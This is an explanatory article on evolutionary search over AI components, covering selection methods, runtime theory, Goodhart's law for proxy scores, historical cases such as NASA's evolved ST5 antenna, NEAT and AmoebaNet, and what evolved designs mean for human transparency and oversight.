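# Evolutionary search over AI components and the difficulty of overseeing it

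## What is evolutionary search, and what does it need in order to run?

Evolutionary search is a method of automated design by trial and error. A computer program starts with a set of designs, makes altered copies of them, gives each copy a numerical score, keeps the better ones and repeats the process from those. Researchers now apply it to AI components, which are parts of an AI system that can be changed separately, such as the layout of a neural network, the rule that trains it, the prompt given to a language model, or the code that lets such a model act on a computer as an agent. People define the score and start the loop, but they do not choose the individual changes, so anyone who later relies on the component has to judge a design that no person drew up.

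### The loop

Each complete design under test is a candidate, and the candidates held at one time form the population. Before the search can run, someone has to choose an encoding, a way of writing candidates so that a program can alter them. A row of yes/no settings can become a string of ones and zeros, a formula can become a tree, and a program can stay as text. The encoding also fixes the search space, the set of designs the search can produce. For example, the search can't change a setting that has no position in the string.

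Users usually sample the starting population at random, as evenly as possible across the search space. Some add a few designs they already know are good, but Eiben and Schoenauer warn in *Evolutionary Computing*, an introduction to the field, that starting with no bias is better than starting with a wrong one. An evaluator (a program, a test suite or sometimes another model) then scores each candidate using a rule called the fitness function.

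New candidates come from mutation, which changes one parent, usually a little, and from crossover, which combines two. Researchers argued for decades over whether crossover is central to the method or a nuisance. Eiben and Schoenauer report a compromise in which crossover is considered helpful when the swapped pieces are meaningful in the problem at hand, while mutation alone may be enough otherwise. In many recent systems, a language model writes the mutations.

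Selection is the rule that decides which candidates become parents or survive. Take four candidates with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2.

- Truncation selection takes a fixed top fraction. With a cut at one half, the candidates scoring 5 and 4 become parents and the others have no chance.
- Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and takes the best of the draw. With draws of two, the four candidates win with probability 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0.
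- Fitness-proportional selection, also known as roulette-wheel selection, gives each candidate a chance in proportion to its score, here 36, 29, 21 and 14 percent.

The choice of selection method can greatly change how strongly the search favors better candidates. Adding 100 points to every score, so that they read 105, 104, 103 and 102, makes fitness-proportional selection close to a blind draw, with every chance within half a percentage point of 25 percent. Truncation and tournament selection are unaffected, since they depend only on the order of the scores. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derived formulas for how many generations the best candidate needs to take over a population if no new variants are added. For 256 candidates with evenly spread scores, the formulas give about 1,400 generations under fitness-proportional selection,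 about ten with tournaments of two and fewer than three with tournaments of sixteen.

Searching too quickly can cause premature convergence, in which the population fills up with near-copies of one early success and loses the variety it needs to find anything else.

Replacement determines which candidates are removed to make room for the children. In some versions the children replace all the parents, while in others they compete with the parents for places. Elitism means carrying the best candidate over unchanged, so that the best score never falls unless evaluation noise gives the same candidate a different score. Many searches also keep an archive of past candidates, including weaker ones, from which the search can branch again. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that evolves computer programs, has one. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes it as a database that stores every new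 program with its result and, when full, ranks the programs by score or by how different they are and deletes some.

The loop stops when it reaches a limit that someone has set, usually a fixed amount of computing or a set period without improvement in the best score. A better design may still exist in either case.

### Eight switches, two generations

Suppose a company has a pipeline that answers staff questions from its own documents, with eight features that can be on or off: (1) removing duplicate documents, (2) splitting long documents into passages, (3) correcting spelling in the question, (4) re-ranking the passages found, (5) putting worked examples in the prompt, (6) asking the model to reason in steps, (7) asking it to quote its source, and (8) running a second pass to check the answer. Suppose also that all eight help equally, and that the score is the number switched on. The search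 program doesn't have this rule and receives only a score for each candidate.

The population has four candidates. Each generation, the two best become parents, and the best one survives unchanged. Three children fill the other places. Two come from crossover, in which the parents swap everything after a random cut point, and the third is a copy of the best candidate with one random switch flipped. If scores tie, the newer candidate ranks higher.

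| Generation | Candidate | Where it came from | Switches 1 to 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | random | 1011 0011 | 5 |
| 0 | B | random | 1101 0100 | 4 |
| 0 | C | random | 0100 1010 | 3 |
| 0 | D | random | 0001 0001 | 2 |
| 1 | A | survivor | 1011 0011 | 5 |
| 1 | E | first four switches of B, last four of A | 1101 0011 | 5 |
| 1 | F | first four of A, last four of B | 1011 0100 | 4 |
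| 1 | G | A with switch 6 flipped | 1011 0111 | 6 |
| 2 | G | survivor | 1011 0111 | 6 |
| 2 | H | first two of E, last six of G | 1111 0111 | 7 |
| 2 | I | first two of G, last six of E | 1001 0011 | 4 |
| 2 | J | G with switch 1 flipped | 0011 0111 | 5 |

Over ten evaluations, out of 256 possible designs, the best score rises from 5 to 6 to 7 and the average from 3.5 to 5 to 5.5. Crossover let candidate H combine switch 2 from E, which G had off, with switches 3 and 6 from G, which E had off. F, I and J were wasted evaluations, which is normal: each scored worse than its only parent or the better of its two parents.

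Switch 5 is off in all four of the final candidates. Only C had it on, and C dropped out at the first selection because its other settings were poor. Crossover can't turn the switch back on, because none of the remaining parents has it on. A mutation can, and flipping one of H's switches at random has a one-in-eight chance of picking switch 5. The setting could also be recovered from C if C were still in an archive.

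### How the cost grows

One could try all 256 designs with eight switches, but fifty switches give 2^50 designs, about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take about 36 million years to evaluate at one per second.

Theorists have studied how an evolutionary search copes with this, mostly using the simplest version, in which one parent produces one child at a time. Each of n switches is flipped independently with probability 1/n, and the child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. When the score is the number of correctly set switches, the search takes about e·n·ln n evaluations on average to get every switch right, where e is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 50, that is roughly 530. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved a sharper formula that includes smaller correction terms. In the form given by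 Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, it lowers the figure for 50 switches to about 443 evaluations, which would take under eight minutes at one per second.

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) bases its proof on the following argument. Suppose s switches are still wrong. The chance that a mutation flips one particular wrong switch and leaves all the others alone is at least 1/(e·n), so the chance of fixing some wrong switch is at least s/(e·n), and the average wait is at most e·n/s evaluations. Adding up the waits from s = n down to s = 1 gives e·n·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), and the bracketed sum grows like ln n. Progress slows as fewer wrong switches remain, and the last of the fifty alone takes about 135 evaluations on average.

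All of this holds only because each correct flip raises the score no matter how the other switches are set. The choices need not matter equally. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr cite a proof that the same leading term applies to any score that is a weighted sum of the settings. But if a setting counts only when all the settings before it are already right, the average rises to about 0.86·n² evaluations, or some 2,140 for n = 50. Hwang and colleagues point to specially built scores on which this algorithm needs on the order of n^n steps, which is much slower than trying all 2^n designs. Those scores are designed to mislead the search. Real problems presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to know in advance where a given one falls.

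An engineer who knew that the fifty choices were independent would need only fifty-one evaluations to find the best design, one to score a starting design and one for each switch, flipped in turn to see whether the score rises. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr note that on problems open to mathematical analysis, methods tailored to the problem are typically much more powerful than evolutionary ones. The case for evolutionary search therefore rests on problems that nobody understands well enough to tailor a method to them.

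### What the score has to be like

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program computes how a tiny change to each adjustable number in the network would alter the error, then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces it. This requires an error that varies smoothly with the numbers. A yes/no switch or a line of code can't be changed by a tiny amount. Evolutionary search can still handle them, because selection compares finished scores without computing how a small adjustment would change them. It also doesn't need a theory of why one design beats another. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function is very often the only information about the problem that the algorithm contains.

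The search depends heavily on its scoring function, which doesn't need to supply a gradient but should give partial credit. If the eight-switch pipeline scored 1 with every switch on and 0 otherwise, selection couldn't tell a nearly correct setting from a bad one, and the search would be guesswork. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it excelled where a smooth score let it improve step by step, and sometimes struggled elsewhere.

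The score also has to be quick to compute. Eiben and Schoenauer put evaluation at 99 percent of the computation in most real problems. *ThetaEvolve* finds that the evaluator often becomes the bottleneck in AlphaEvolve-style searches, where a single evaluation may have a limit of 1,000 seconds. If each evaluation took that long, the 443 evaluations of the fifty-switch problem would take about five days when run one after another.

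Scoring has to be automatic because a run produces too many programs for people to score by hand. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a Google DeepMind study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that one run can last several days and produce many tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Spending five minutes on each of 20,000 programs would take a person almost 1,700 hours.

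Scoring also has to be repeatable. If the same candidate gets 71 today and 64 tomorrow, selection partly rewards luck. The evaluators that Georgiev and colleagues describe are deterministic, meaning that the same program gets the same score every time. This is easy to achieve in mathematics, where a program can check a packing of spheres or count the edges of a graph exactly.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that evolutionary search systems work only where evaluators exist, and that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often lack cheap, clear, low-noise ones. AI components vary in how easily they can be evaluated. A short script can time a piece of code, but it can't determine whether an assistant's answers are honest or useful to the person asking.

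### The score as a stand-in

In the eight-switch example, the score was the goal by definition. A real company would want its staff to get correct and useful answers, which no program can measure directly. The company might store 500 past questions with approved answers and count how many of the system's answers match. That count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. It leaves out questions nobody has asked yet, and a good answer can fail to match because of its wording.

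Goodhart's law is the standard warning about proxies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in the 1970s, Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart's point was that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The same work applies the law to AI benchmarks, arguing that a benchmark is valid only while its score tracks the ability it is meant to detect, and that optimising for the score weakens that link.

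Goodhart's law is too strong as a slogan, since many measures remain useful after they become targets. Majka and El-Mhamdi try to identify when the law holds. They write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the measurement error. In their model, optimising means considering only designs whose score exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. They track the average of G among the designs that remain.

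If G and the error ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the average of G keeps rising with the threshold. If the two are also unrelated and G has twice the variance of ξ, about two thirds of each further point of score is real gain and one third is error. As the threshold rises, the correlation between the score M and G among the remaining designs falls towards zero, so the score becomes a worse guide to which of them is best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case because the goal still improves.

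The outcome is different when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good design. In the worked example, where large errors also tend to come with low values of G, the average of G falls towards its minimum as the score climbs. A test suite with one exploitable gap, through which a useless program could get full marks, is probably closer to this case than to the bell curves. The results describe a limit in which the threshold rises forever, and a real search stops somewhere, so they are a better guide to which way G eventually moves than to how soon trouble starts. They are still a reason to ask how large an evaluator's worst errors are, since its average error may look fine.

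More searching does not correct a wrong target. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that makes several variants of itself in each generation and keeps the one nearest to the evaluator's target. With the right target, making five variants per generation instead of one cuts the time needed to remove 99 percent of the initial shortfall from 6.2 generations to 4.1. With a wrong target, the agent approaches that target at the same long-run rate, and extra variants speed this up too, but the true shortfall settles at a fixed amount above zero. Someone who watched only the evaluator's figures would see steady improvement in both cases. The model favours the search by assuming that every variant moves some way towards the evaluator's target, but this problem does not depend on that assumption.

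### Design by hand, and what people still decide

In a hand-designed pipeline, by contrast, people choose and revise the components and use automation only to test or tune them. An engineer in charge of the document pipeline might read fifty failed answers, notice that the right passage often turned up in tenth place, add re-ranking, run the 500 questions and keep the change if the count went up. An evolutionary search may well use the same test, and Goodhart's law applies just as much to the hand-designed pipeline, since teams also tune systems to benchmarks by hand. But a person has a reason for each change they make by hand, and a team tries dozens of variants where a search may try tens of thousands.

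Evolutionary search does not remove people from the work so much as move them. Lecture notes from the University of Virginia put it as a division of labour, in which people define "what" and the system finds "how". In practice, people still decide:

- The search space. In AlphaEvolve, as *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) explains for mathematicians, the user marks one region of a program as open to change, and the rest stays fixed.
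- The fitness function, together with the evaluator that computes it. The same paper notes that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever objective this fixed part measures, and Bäuerle and colleagues add that the system cannot modify the evaluation function.
- The selection rule, including elitism, the archive and the size of the population. Many users leave these at their defaults, which is also a decision.
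- The budget: how many evaluations to pay for, and when to stop.

The fitness function is the hard part, and people seldom get it right on the first try. Bäuerle and colleagues followed eleven mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months. Although they were experts working on problems with exact answers, the mathematicians often discovered what they wanted to ask by seeing what the system did with an earlier version of the question. In internal tests of the same interface, users' first problem descriptions were not always fully correct, and neither were the set-ups generated from them.

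We need two terms to compare the ways of working. Transparency is how far people can tell what a component does, how it works and why it was chosen. Oversight is people's ability to notice a problem in a system or its development, and to correct or stop it. Lo and Zhao likewise want people to be able to reject an unsafe change, redirect the work and intervene, rather than only watch results.

A transparent design can still be hard to oversee. Candidate H in the eight-switch example is easy to read because every switch has a plain meaning, and anyone can turn a switch off again. But the only recorded reason for its re-ranking step is that designs containing it scored well. H lacks worked examples only because candidate C had a bad first round, and an engineer who inherited H could easily mistake that omission for a deliberate choice.

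## Where did evolutionary search come from, and where did it beat design by hand?

Several groups invented evolutionary search separately between the 1950s and the 1970s, while working on subjects as different as factory settings, wind-tunnel models, prediction machines and a general theory of adaptation. Some of the earliest versions tested candidates in a real factory or wind tunnel because no computer model of the problem existed.

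### Factories, prediction machines and wind tunnels

The statistician George Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, argued that a shortage of technical staff was holding back industrial processes, and proposed that plant workers run experiments during normal production. *Process Improvement Through Evolutionary Operation* (Sorensen, 1960) describes how workers vary a few influential settings at a time and gradually move the process in the better direction. The changes have to be very small so that the plant doesn't produce defective goods during the experiments. This is recognisably a loop of variation and selection, although people carried out every step.

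Lawrence Fogel wanted to build artificial intelligence. He thought that intelligent behaviour depends on predicting one's surroundings, so he evolved finite-state machines, simple devices that read one symbol at a time, output a symbol and switch to another internal state. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, mutated a machine at random, ran parent and offspring over the history seen so far, and kept whichever scored better. Fogel called this evolutionary programming.

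In Berlin, Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert were trying to reduce the drag on a foldable plate in a wind tunnel, and they expected to end up with a flat plate. Adjusting one joint at a time and following the estimated slope both got stuck at an S-shaped fold. Making small random changes and keeping them only when drag fell solved the problem, and the group reported this in 1964. Schwefel later applied the method, which they called an evolution strategy, to a jet nozzle carrying a mixture of two phases, such as liquid and gas. According to TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES*, he had no simulation, so he built nozzles out of conical pieces and measured them. Mutations could duplicate or delete a piece, so the design could change length.

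### The one-fifth rule

When the settings are numbers, the search has to set how far each mutation moves them. Very small steps often succeed but gain little, while large ones almost always overshoot. Rechenberg's rule, from the early 1970s, enlarges the steps if more than one mutation in five improves on the parent and shrinks them if fewer do.

Suppose a design has 100 numerical settings and lies 10 units from the best design, with the score depending only on that distance. Each mutation adds a random amount to every setting, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This moves the design σ·z units towards the best design, where z is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The rest of the movement is sideways and adds roughly 100·σ²/(2·10) = 5σ² to the distance, so the mutated design is better only when z exceeds 5σ.

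| Step size σ | Mutations that succeed | Average gain per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.004 |
| 0.12 | 27% | 0.020 |
| 0.40 | 2% | 0.003 |

Schwefel's version of the rule multiplies the step size σ by 0.85 when successes are too rare and divides it by 0.85 when they are too common. Starting from 0.40, five or six reductions bring σ to about 0.17. At that size, one mutation in five succeeds and the average gain is more than 90 percent of the best possible. As the design gets closer to the target, successes become rarer and the rule shrinks the steps again.

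The ideal success rate is about 27 percent on this problem and about 18 percent when the search has to travel down a narrow corridor. Rechenberg chose one fifth as a round figure between the two. The rule can fail at a sharp ridge, where successes may be rare however small the steps are. The search then shrinks its steps toward zero while it is still far from the best design.

### Learning the shape of the landscape

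A single step size works badly when settings depend on each other. If raising the temperature helps only when the pressure rises too, the good designs lie along a narrow diagonal band, and random steps of equal size in all directions mostly land outside it. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in the 1990s, learns to take longer steps along the band than across it.

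Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes the search as a cloud of possible candidates with a centre m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C. The matrix is a table recording how widely each setting varies and which settings vary together. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of candidates at random from the cloud.
2. Rank them by score and move m to a weighted average of roughly the best half.
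3. Change C so that steps like the successful ones become more likely.
4. Enlarge or shrink σ.

The simplest form of the third step uses only the best candidate. If y is the step from the old centre to that candidate, divided by σ, then

C_new = (1 − c)·C + c·y·yᵀ

where c is a learning rate and y·yᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in y. In Hansen's two-setting illustration, the cloud starts as a circle with a spread of 1 in every direction, c is 0.17 and the successful step is (−0.59, −2.2). The update widens the spread along that step to about 1.31 and narrows it at right angles to about 0.91. Repeating this over many generations turns the circle into an ellipse that lies along the valley.

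Starting the steps from the old centre matters because, on a steady slope, the selected candidates bunch together ahead of it. Measuring their spread around their own average instead would narrow the cloud in the direction of progress, and Hansen warns that methods which do this are prone to premature convergence.

A step and its exact opposite have the same effect on C, so the algorithm also keeps a running sum of recent moves of the centre, called the evolution path. Moves in a consistent direction add up and back-and-forth moves cancel. The algorithm uses the length of this path, instead of the one-fifth rule, to adjust σ. A path longer than random movement would produce is a sign that σ is too small, and a shorter one is a sign that it is too large.

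On bowl-shaped problems, C should come to approximate the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the bowl curves, although the algorithm never computes a derivative. Hansen notes strong evidence, but no rigorous proof, that this is the best shape for the cloud. The method is still being developed, and *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) offers a framework for modern variants. Its main limit is the size of the matrix, which has 55 distinct entries for ten settings but about 500 billion for a neural network with a million weights, so the full version is impractical for large networks.

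### Holland's schemas

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, was after a general account of adaptation in nature and in machines. His genetic algorithm, set out in a 1975 book, evolves strings of ones and zeros and relies heavily on crossover. To explain why this should work, Holland looked at schemas, which are patterns that fix some positions of the string and leave the others open. His schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many copies of a pattern H to expect in the next generation under fitness-proportional selection:

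expected copies ≥ m · (f_H / f_avg) · (1 − p_c·d/(L − 1) − p_m·k)

Here m is the current number of copies of the pattern, f_H is the average score of the candidates containing it, and f_avg is the average score of the whole population. The last bracket allows for copies that crossover and mutation break up. In it, L is the length of the string, d is the distance between the first and last fixed positions, k is the number of fixed positions, and p_c and p_m are the rates of crossover and mutation.

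In the eight-switch example, A is the only one of the four starting candidates with switches 3 and 4 both on. It scores 5 against an average of 3.5, so selection alone would produce an average of 1.43 copies of that pattern. If every pair of parents undergoes crossover and nothing mutates, one cut in seven falls between the two switches, so the lower bound on expected copies is 1.43 × 6/7, or about 1.22. A is also the only candidate with switches 1 and 8 both on, but every cut falls between those two, so the lower bound for that pattern is zero. Short patterns with above-average scores spread, and Holland's building-block hypothesis is that crossover then combines them into better and better designs.

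The main criticism is that the theorem is true but doesn't show that the search works. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, gives the example of a problem where one design scores highly and all others score equally poorly. Once the population contains the good design, its patterns spread as the theorem predicts, yet crossover mostly produces more poor designs. The search beats random sampling only if parents with better scores tend to produce better children, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. *Schemata as Building Blocks*, by Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre, defends a revised version, using an exact equation for how crossover builds patterns out of smaller ones. The equation replaces a pattern's ordinary score with an "effective fitness", so it doesn't support the original inference.

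Holland helped test the hypothesis in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, written with Mitchell and Forrest. The paper used a 64-bit problem that should have been ideal for crossover, with eight blocks of eight bits and a reward for each completed block. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average, compared with 6,179 for a much simpler search that flipped one random bit of a single string at a time and kept the result unless it was worse.

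The trouble was hitchhiking, in which a string with a completed block spread quickly through the population and carried with it wrong bits from elsewhere in the string. By the paper's formula, an idealised algorithm that recognised good blocks in advance would need only about 700 evaluations, so crossover could help in principle. On a redesigned 128-bit problem, the genetic algorithm reached the intermediate stages before the simple search, though neither finished within a million evaluations.

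John Koza extended the approach from strings to whole programs, most fully in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. He represented programs as trees, with operations at the branching points and inputs at the tips, and crossover swapped branches between two trees. He wanted computers to solve problems without a person specifying the form of the solution, and he applied the same method to tasks as different as fitting formulas to data and controlling simulated robots. Programs could change size during the search, and they often grew by accumulating code that did nothing useful.

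### No free lunch

By the 1990s, people were making general claims for several of the many search methods. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no such claim can hold. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states, all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions. Only evaluations of new designs count in this comparison.

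A small example with three designs, each scoring 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible tables of scores. Any search finds a 1 on its first test in four of the tables, on its second in two and on its third in one, and the last table contains no 1. Using the first result to choose which design to test next doesn't change these counts, because across all eight tables the first score carries no information about the others.

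Real problems are different, because similar designs tend to have similar scores. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms tie over a finite set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling any problem's scores among its designs always gives another problem in the set. If the document pipeline's scores were shuffled, an engineer could not use one design's score to predict the score after flipping one switch. Igel and Toussaint conclude that classes of practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition. For designs described by continuous numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that the no-free-lunch result fails except in a few extreme cases.

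So the theorem allows evolutionary search to beat guessing on a real engineering problem, but it implies that any advantage comes from a fit between how the search varies designs and the structure of the problem. This is close to Altenberg's point about parents and children. Anyone relying on the method for a new kind of problem needs evidence from that kind of problem.

### An antenna that flew

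The best-documented engineering success is an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three satellites weighing about 25 kilograms each. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) report in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that the antenna had to weigh under 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and lose little signal to reflection at two frequencies, 8,470 and about 7,209 megahertz. It also had to radiate at least as strongly from 40 to 80 degrees off its axis, all the way round, as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in every direction.

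One of the team's two searches had a population of 200 small programs. Each program was a tree of instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" and "rotate by this angle", that built one arm of a four-armed antenna. A standard electromagnetic simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, evaluated the designs. The fitness function multiplied three penalties, for reflected signal, weak gain and the number of directions in which gain fell below the minimum.

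The team took two precautions in case the built antennas performed differently from the simulated ones. It set the search's target gain slightly above the requirement. The evaluator also simulated each design several times, with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and scored it on the worst result. To save time, the simulator treated the satellite's surface as an infinite plane, so the team re-analysed the good designs on a surface of the right size and shape. It then built the best ones and measured them in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The team reported that its leading design met all the requirements, although the measured reflection was slightly over the limit. It attributed the excess to the test equipment.

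Then NASA changed the orbit, so the antenna also needed a usable signal along its axis, where the symmetrical four-armed design produced none. The team switched to a single unbranched arm, rewrote parts of the fitness function, and had a new prototype within a month.

A contractor at New Mexico State University had meanwhile designed a four-wire helical antenna by conventional methods. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that on a mock-up of the satellite, two helical antennas reached 38 percent efficiency, one helical and one evolved antenna together reached 80 percent, and two evolved antennas reached 93 percent. They estimate that the first evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the helical one about five.

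I't would be a mistake to read those figures as a clean contest between methods.

The evolutionary team made the comparison itself, did not repeat its runs to measure the role of luck, and did not test any other automated search. Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote in a competition entry that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission requirements. According to the 2003 paper, mission managers had also issued a list of "desired" figures, the contractor designed to those, and the managers accepted the result. Carlisle and Webb add in *Space Technology 5* that the contractor's helix had a beam shaped for the original orbit, so part of the gap may come from the change of orbit. The quick redesign is stronger evidence for the method, and Carlisle and Webb, who worked at NASA Goddard but not on the evolutionary team, call it the most significant advantage.

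Before launch, NASA ran qualification tests on all components and exposed the assembled satellites to vibration, shock, heat, vacuum and electromagnetic interference. Each satellite carried one helix antenna and one evolved antenna, pointing in opposite directions. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 and completed their 90-day mission, and Carlisle and Webb report that the evolved antennas performed very well.

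The winning shape looked like a bent paper clip. The team thought expert designers would be unlikely to produce anything like its first design. Nobody had to understand the shape to approve it, because the requirements were short and physical, and engineers could measure the finished object against them without the simulator that had guided the search.

### From antennas to neural networks

Researchers were evolving neural networks well before ST5. *The Genesys System* describes simulated ants that had to follow a broken, winding trail, each controlled by either a finite-state machine or a small neural network. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the ants followed the trail nearly perfectly. In most work of this kind, a person designed the network's layout and the search set only its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another.

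NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, evolved the layout as well. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published it in 2002. Its networks start with inputs connected directly to outputs, and mutations can change a weight, add a connection or insert a new unit into an existing connection. Two difficulties had held back earlier attempts:

- Crossover between networks with different layouts tends to produce broken children, because the same job may sit in different places in the two parents. NEAT gives every new connection a number when it first appears, and crossover lines up connections with the same number.
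- A new unit usually lowers the score until the search has tuned its weights, so selection would remove it too early. NEAT groups similar networks into species and has them compete mainly within their own group, which gives a new layout time to improve.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on a simulated cart that had to keep two poles of different lengths upright. The network received no information about how fast the cart or the poles were moving. NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 169,000 for the best earlier method they tested it against. One of its solutions had a single hidden unit with a connection back to itself. Stanley and Miikkulainen examined this solution and worked out that the unit tracked whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other, so the network didn't need to calculate the speed of each pole separately.

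## How are network architectures and learning algorithms evolved?

NEAT used evolution to set every weight of its small networks. Modern networks have millions of weights or more, so later searches used evolution to propose architectures and gradient descent to train the weights. Each candidate's score is the accuracy of its trained network, so scoring one candidate requires training a network, which can take hours.

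### AmoebaNet

The best-known search of this kind, by a team at Google, produced the image classifier AmoebaNet-A. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) reported that it was the first evolved design to beat hand-designed ones on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes.

The encoding describes only two small modules, called cells, which the search designs. The normal cell keeps the image at the same size, and the reduction cell shrinks it. Copies of these two cells fill a stack whose structure an earlier project, NASNet, had already fixed.

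A cell takes the outputs of the two cells before it as inputs and builds five intermediate results in sequence. For each result, the encoding specifies two earlier results and one operation to apply to each, and the cell adds the two outcomes. There are eight operations, all standard parts of image networks, such as averaging over a three-by-three patch. This makes twenty choices per cell and forty per candidate, which allows about 3 × 10^29 combinations, although many of them describe the same network.

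The search ran as follows:

1. Start with 100 random architectures. Train each one for 25 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and score it on 5,000 images kept out of the training.
2. Draw 25 candidates at random and take the best as the parent.
3. Copy the parent with one random change, which either redirects an input to a different earlier result or swaps one operation for another. About one copy in twenty stays unchanged.
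4. Train and score the child, add it to the population, and remove the oldest candidate.

Each run stopped at 20,000 models, after about seven days on 450 graphics processors (GPUs), or just under four GPU-hours per model.

The team compared evolution with random search and with reinforcement learning, in which a second neural network makes the architecture choices one at a time and learns from the resulting accuracy. They ran each method five times, using the same code to build, train and score the networks. Evolution got halfway to its final accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning needed. By 20,000 models, the two were about equally accurate, and both were ahead of random search. The evolved networks also needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning.

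On ImageNet, AmoebaNet-A classified 82.8 percent of the images correctly, compared with 82.7 percent for the best NASNet design, which was found by reinforcement learning, and 81.5 percent for the best hand-designed network in the comparison. A version of AmoebaNet-A more than five times as large reached 83.9 percent, a record at the time.

The team also learned from the runs. The final populations favoured cells in which many results fed directly into the output, and the team confirmed with separate training runs that this raises accuracy. For a later version, AmoebaNet-D, team members looked at which mutations were still helping late in a search and applied more of the same kind by hand. AmoebaNet-D won a Stanford competition for the lowest ImageNet training cost, at $49.30.

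### Why the oldest candidate goes

The search removes the oldest candidate, even though it may also be the best, because evaluation noise makes some candidates look better than they are.

The ordinary tournament removes the worst candidate in each draw, so a candidate with a very lucky score can stay for the rest of the run. With draws of 25 from a population of 100, the top scorer appears in about 22 percent of draws. If nothing overtook it, it could produce some 4,400 children over 20,000 cycles. Removing candidates by age instead limits it to 100 cycles and about 22 children. After that, its architecture survives only through copies and near-copies, which the evaluator trains from scratch. A design that scored well by luck usually doesn't score well again, and its lineage ends. Real and colleagues describe this as a form of regularization, a general term for methods that stop a system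 from fitting noise, and so call the method "regularized evolution".

There is fairly good evidence that removal by age works, but less evidence for this explanation of why. In small experiments, removal by age gave higher final accuracy on four of five combinations of dataset and search space. The exception was a cut-down ImageNet, where the runs were very short. The team also built a toy problem much like the eight-switch example, scored by the fraction of switches set correctly, plus noise of about one percentage point. Removal by age never did worse there, and its advantage grew with the number of switches. This shows the mechanism can work, but the team still calls the explanation a conjecture for real networks.

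Removing models by age doesn't stop the algorithm from returning a model that scored well by luck, because at the end it picks the highest scorer from its whole history. To guard against this, the team took about twenty of the best models from each run, enlarged them and trained them again for much longer before comparing them.

### The random-search objection

Experts had chosen the eight operations and the way the cells were stacked, so perhaps almost any cell built this way would have performed well. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested how well random search performs in a search space of this type.

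One random search method uses weight sharing to avoid training every candidate from scratch. A single large set of weights serves all architectures, and each training step picks a random architecture and adjusts only the weights it uses. The program then scores thousands of random architectures with the shared weights and trains the best one separately in full. It does not mutate architectures or derive one candidate from another.

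On CIFAR-10, the network found by random search had an average error of 2.85 percent, compared with a published 2.76 percent for DARTS, a leading method that searches by gradient descent. On Penn Treebank, a text-prediction benchmark where lower scores are better, random search scored 55.5 and DARTS 55.7. Random search had looked much weaker in earlier papers, but one of those results was based on a single random architecture, and another on 8 for one benchmark and 24 for the other. Li and Talwalkar also checked twelve recent conference papers on architecture search and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

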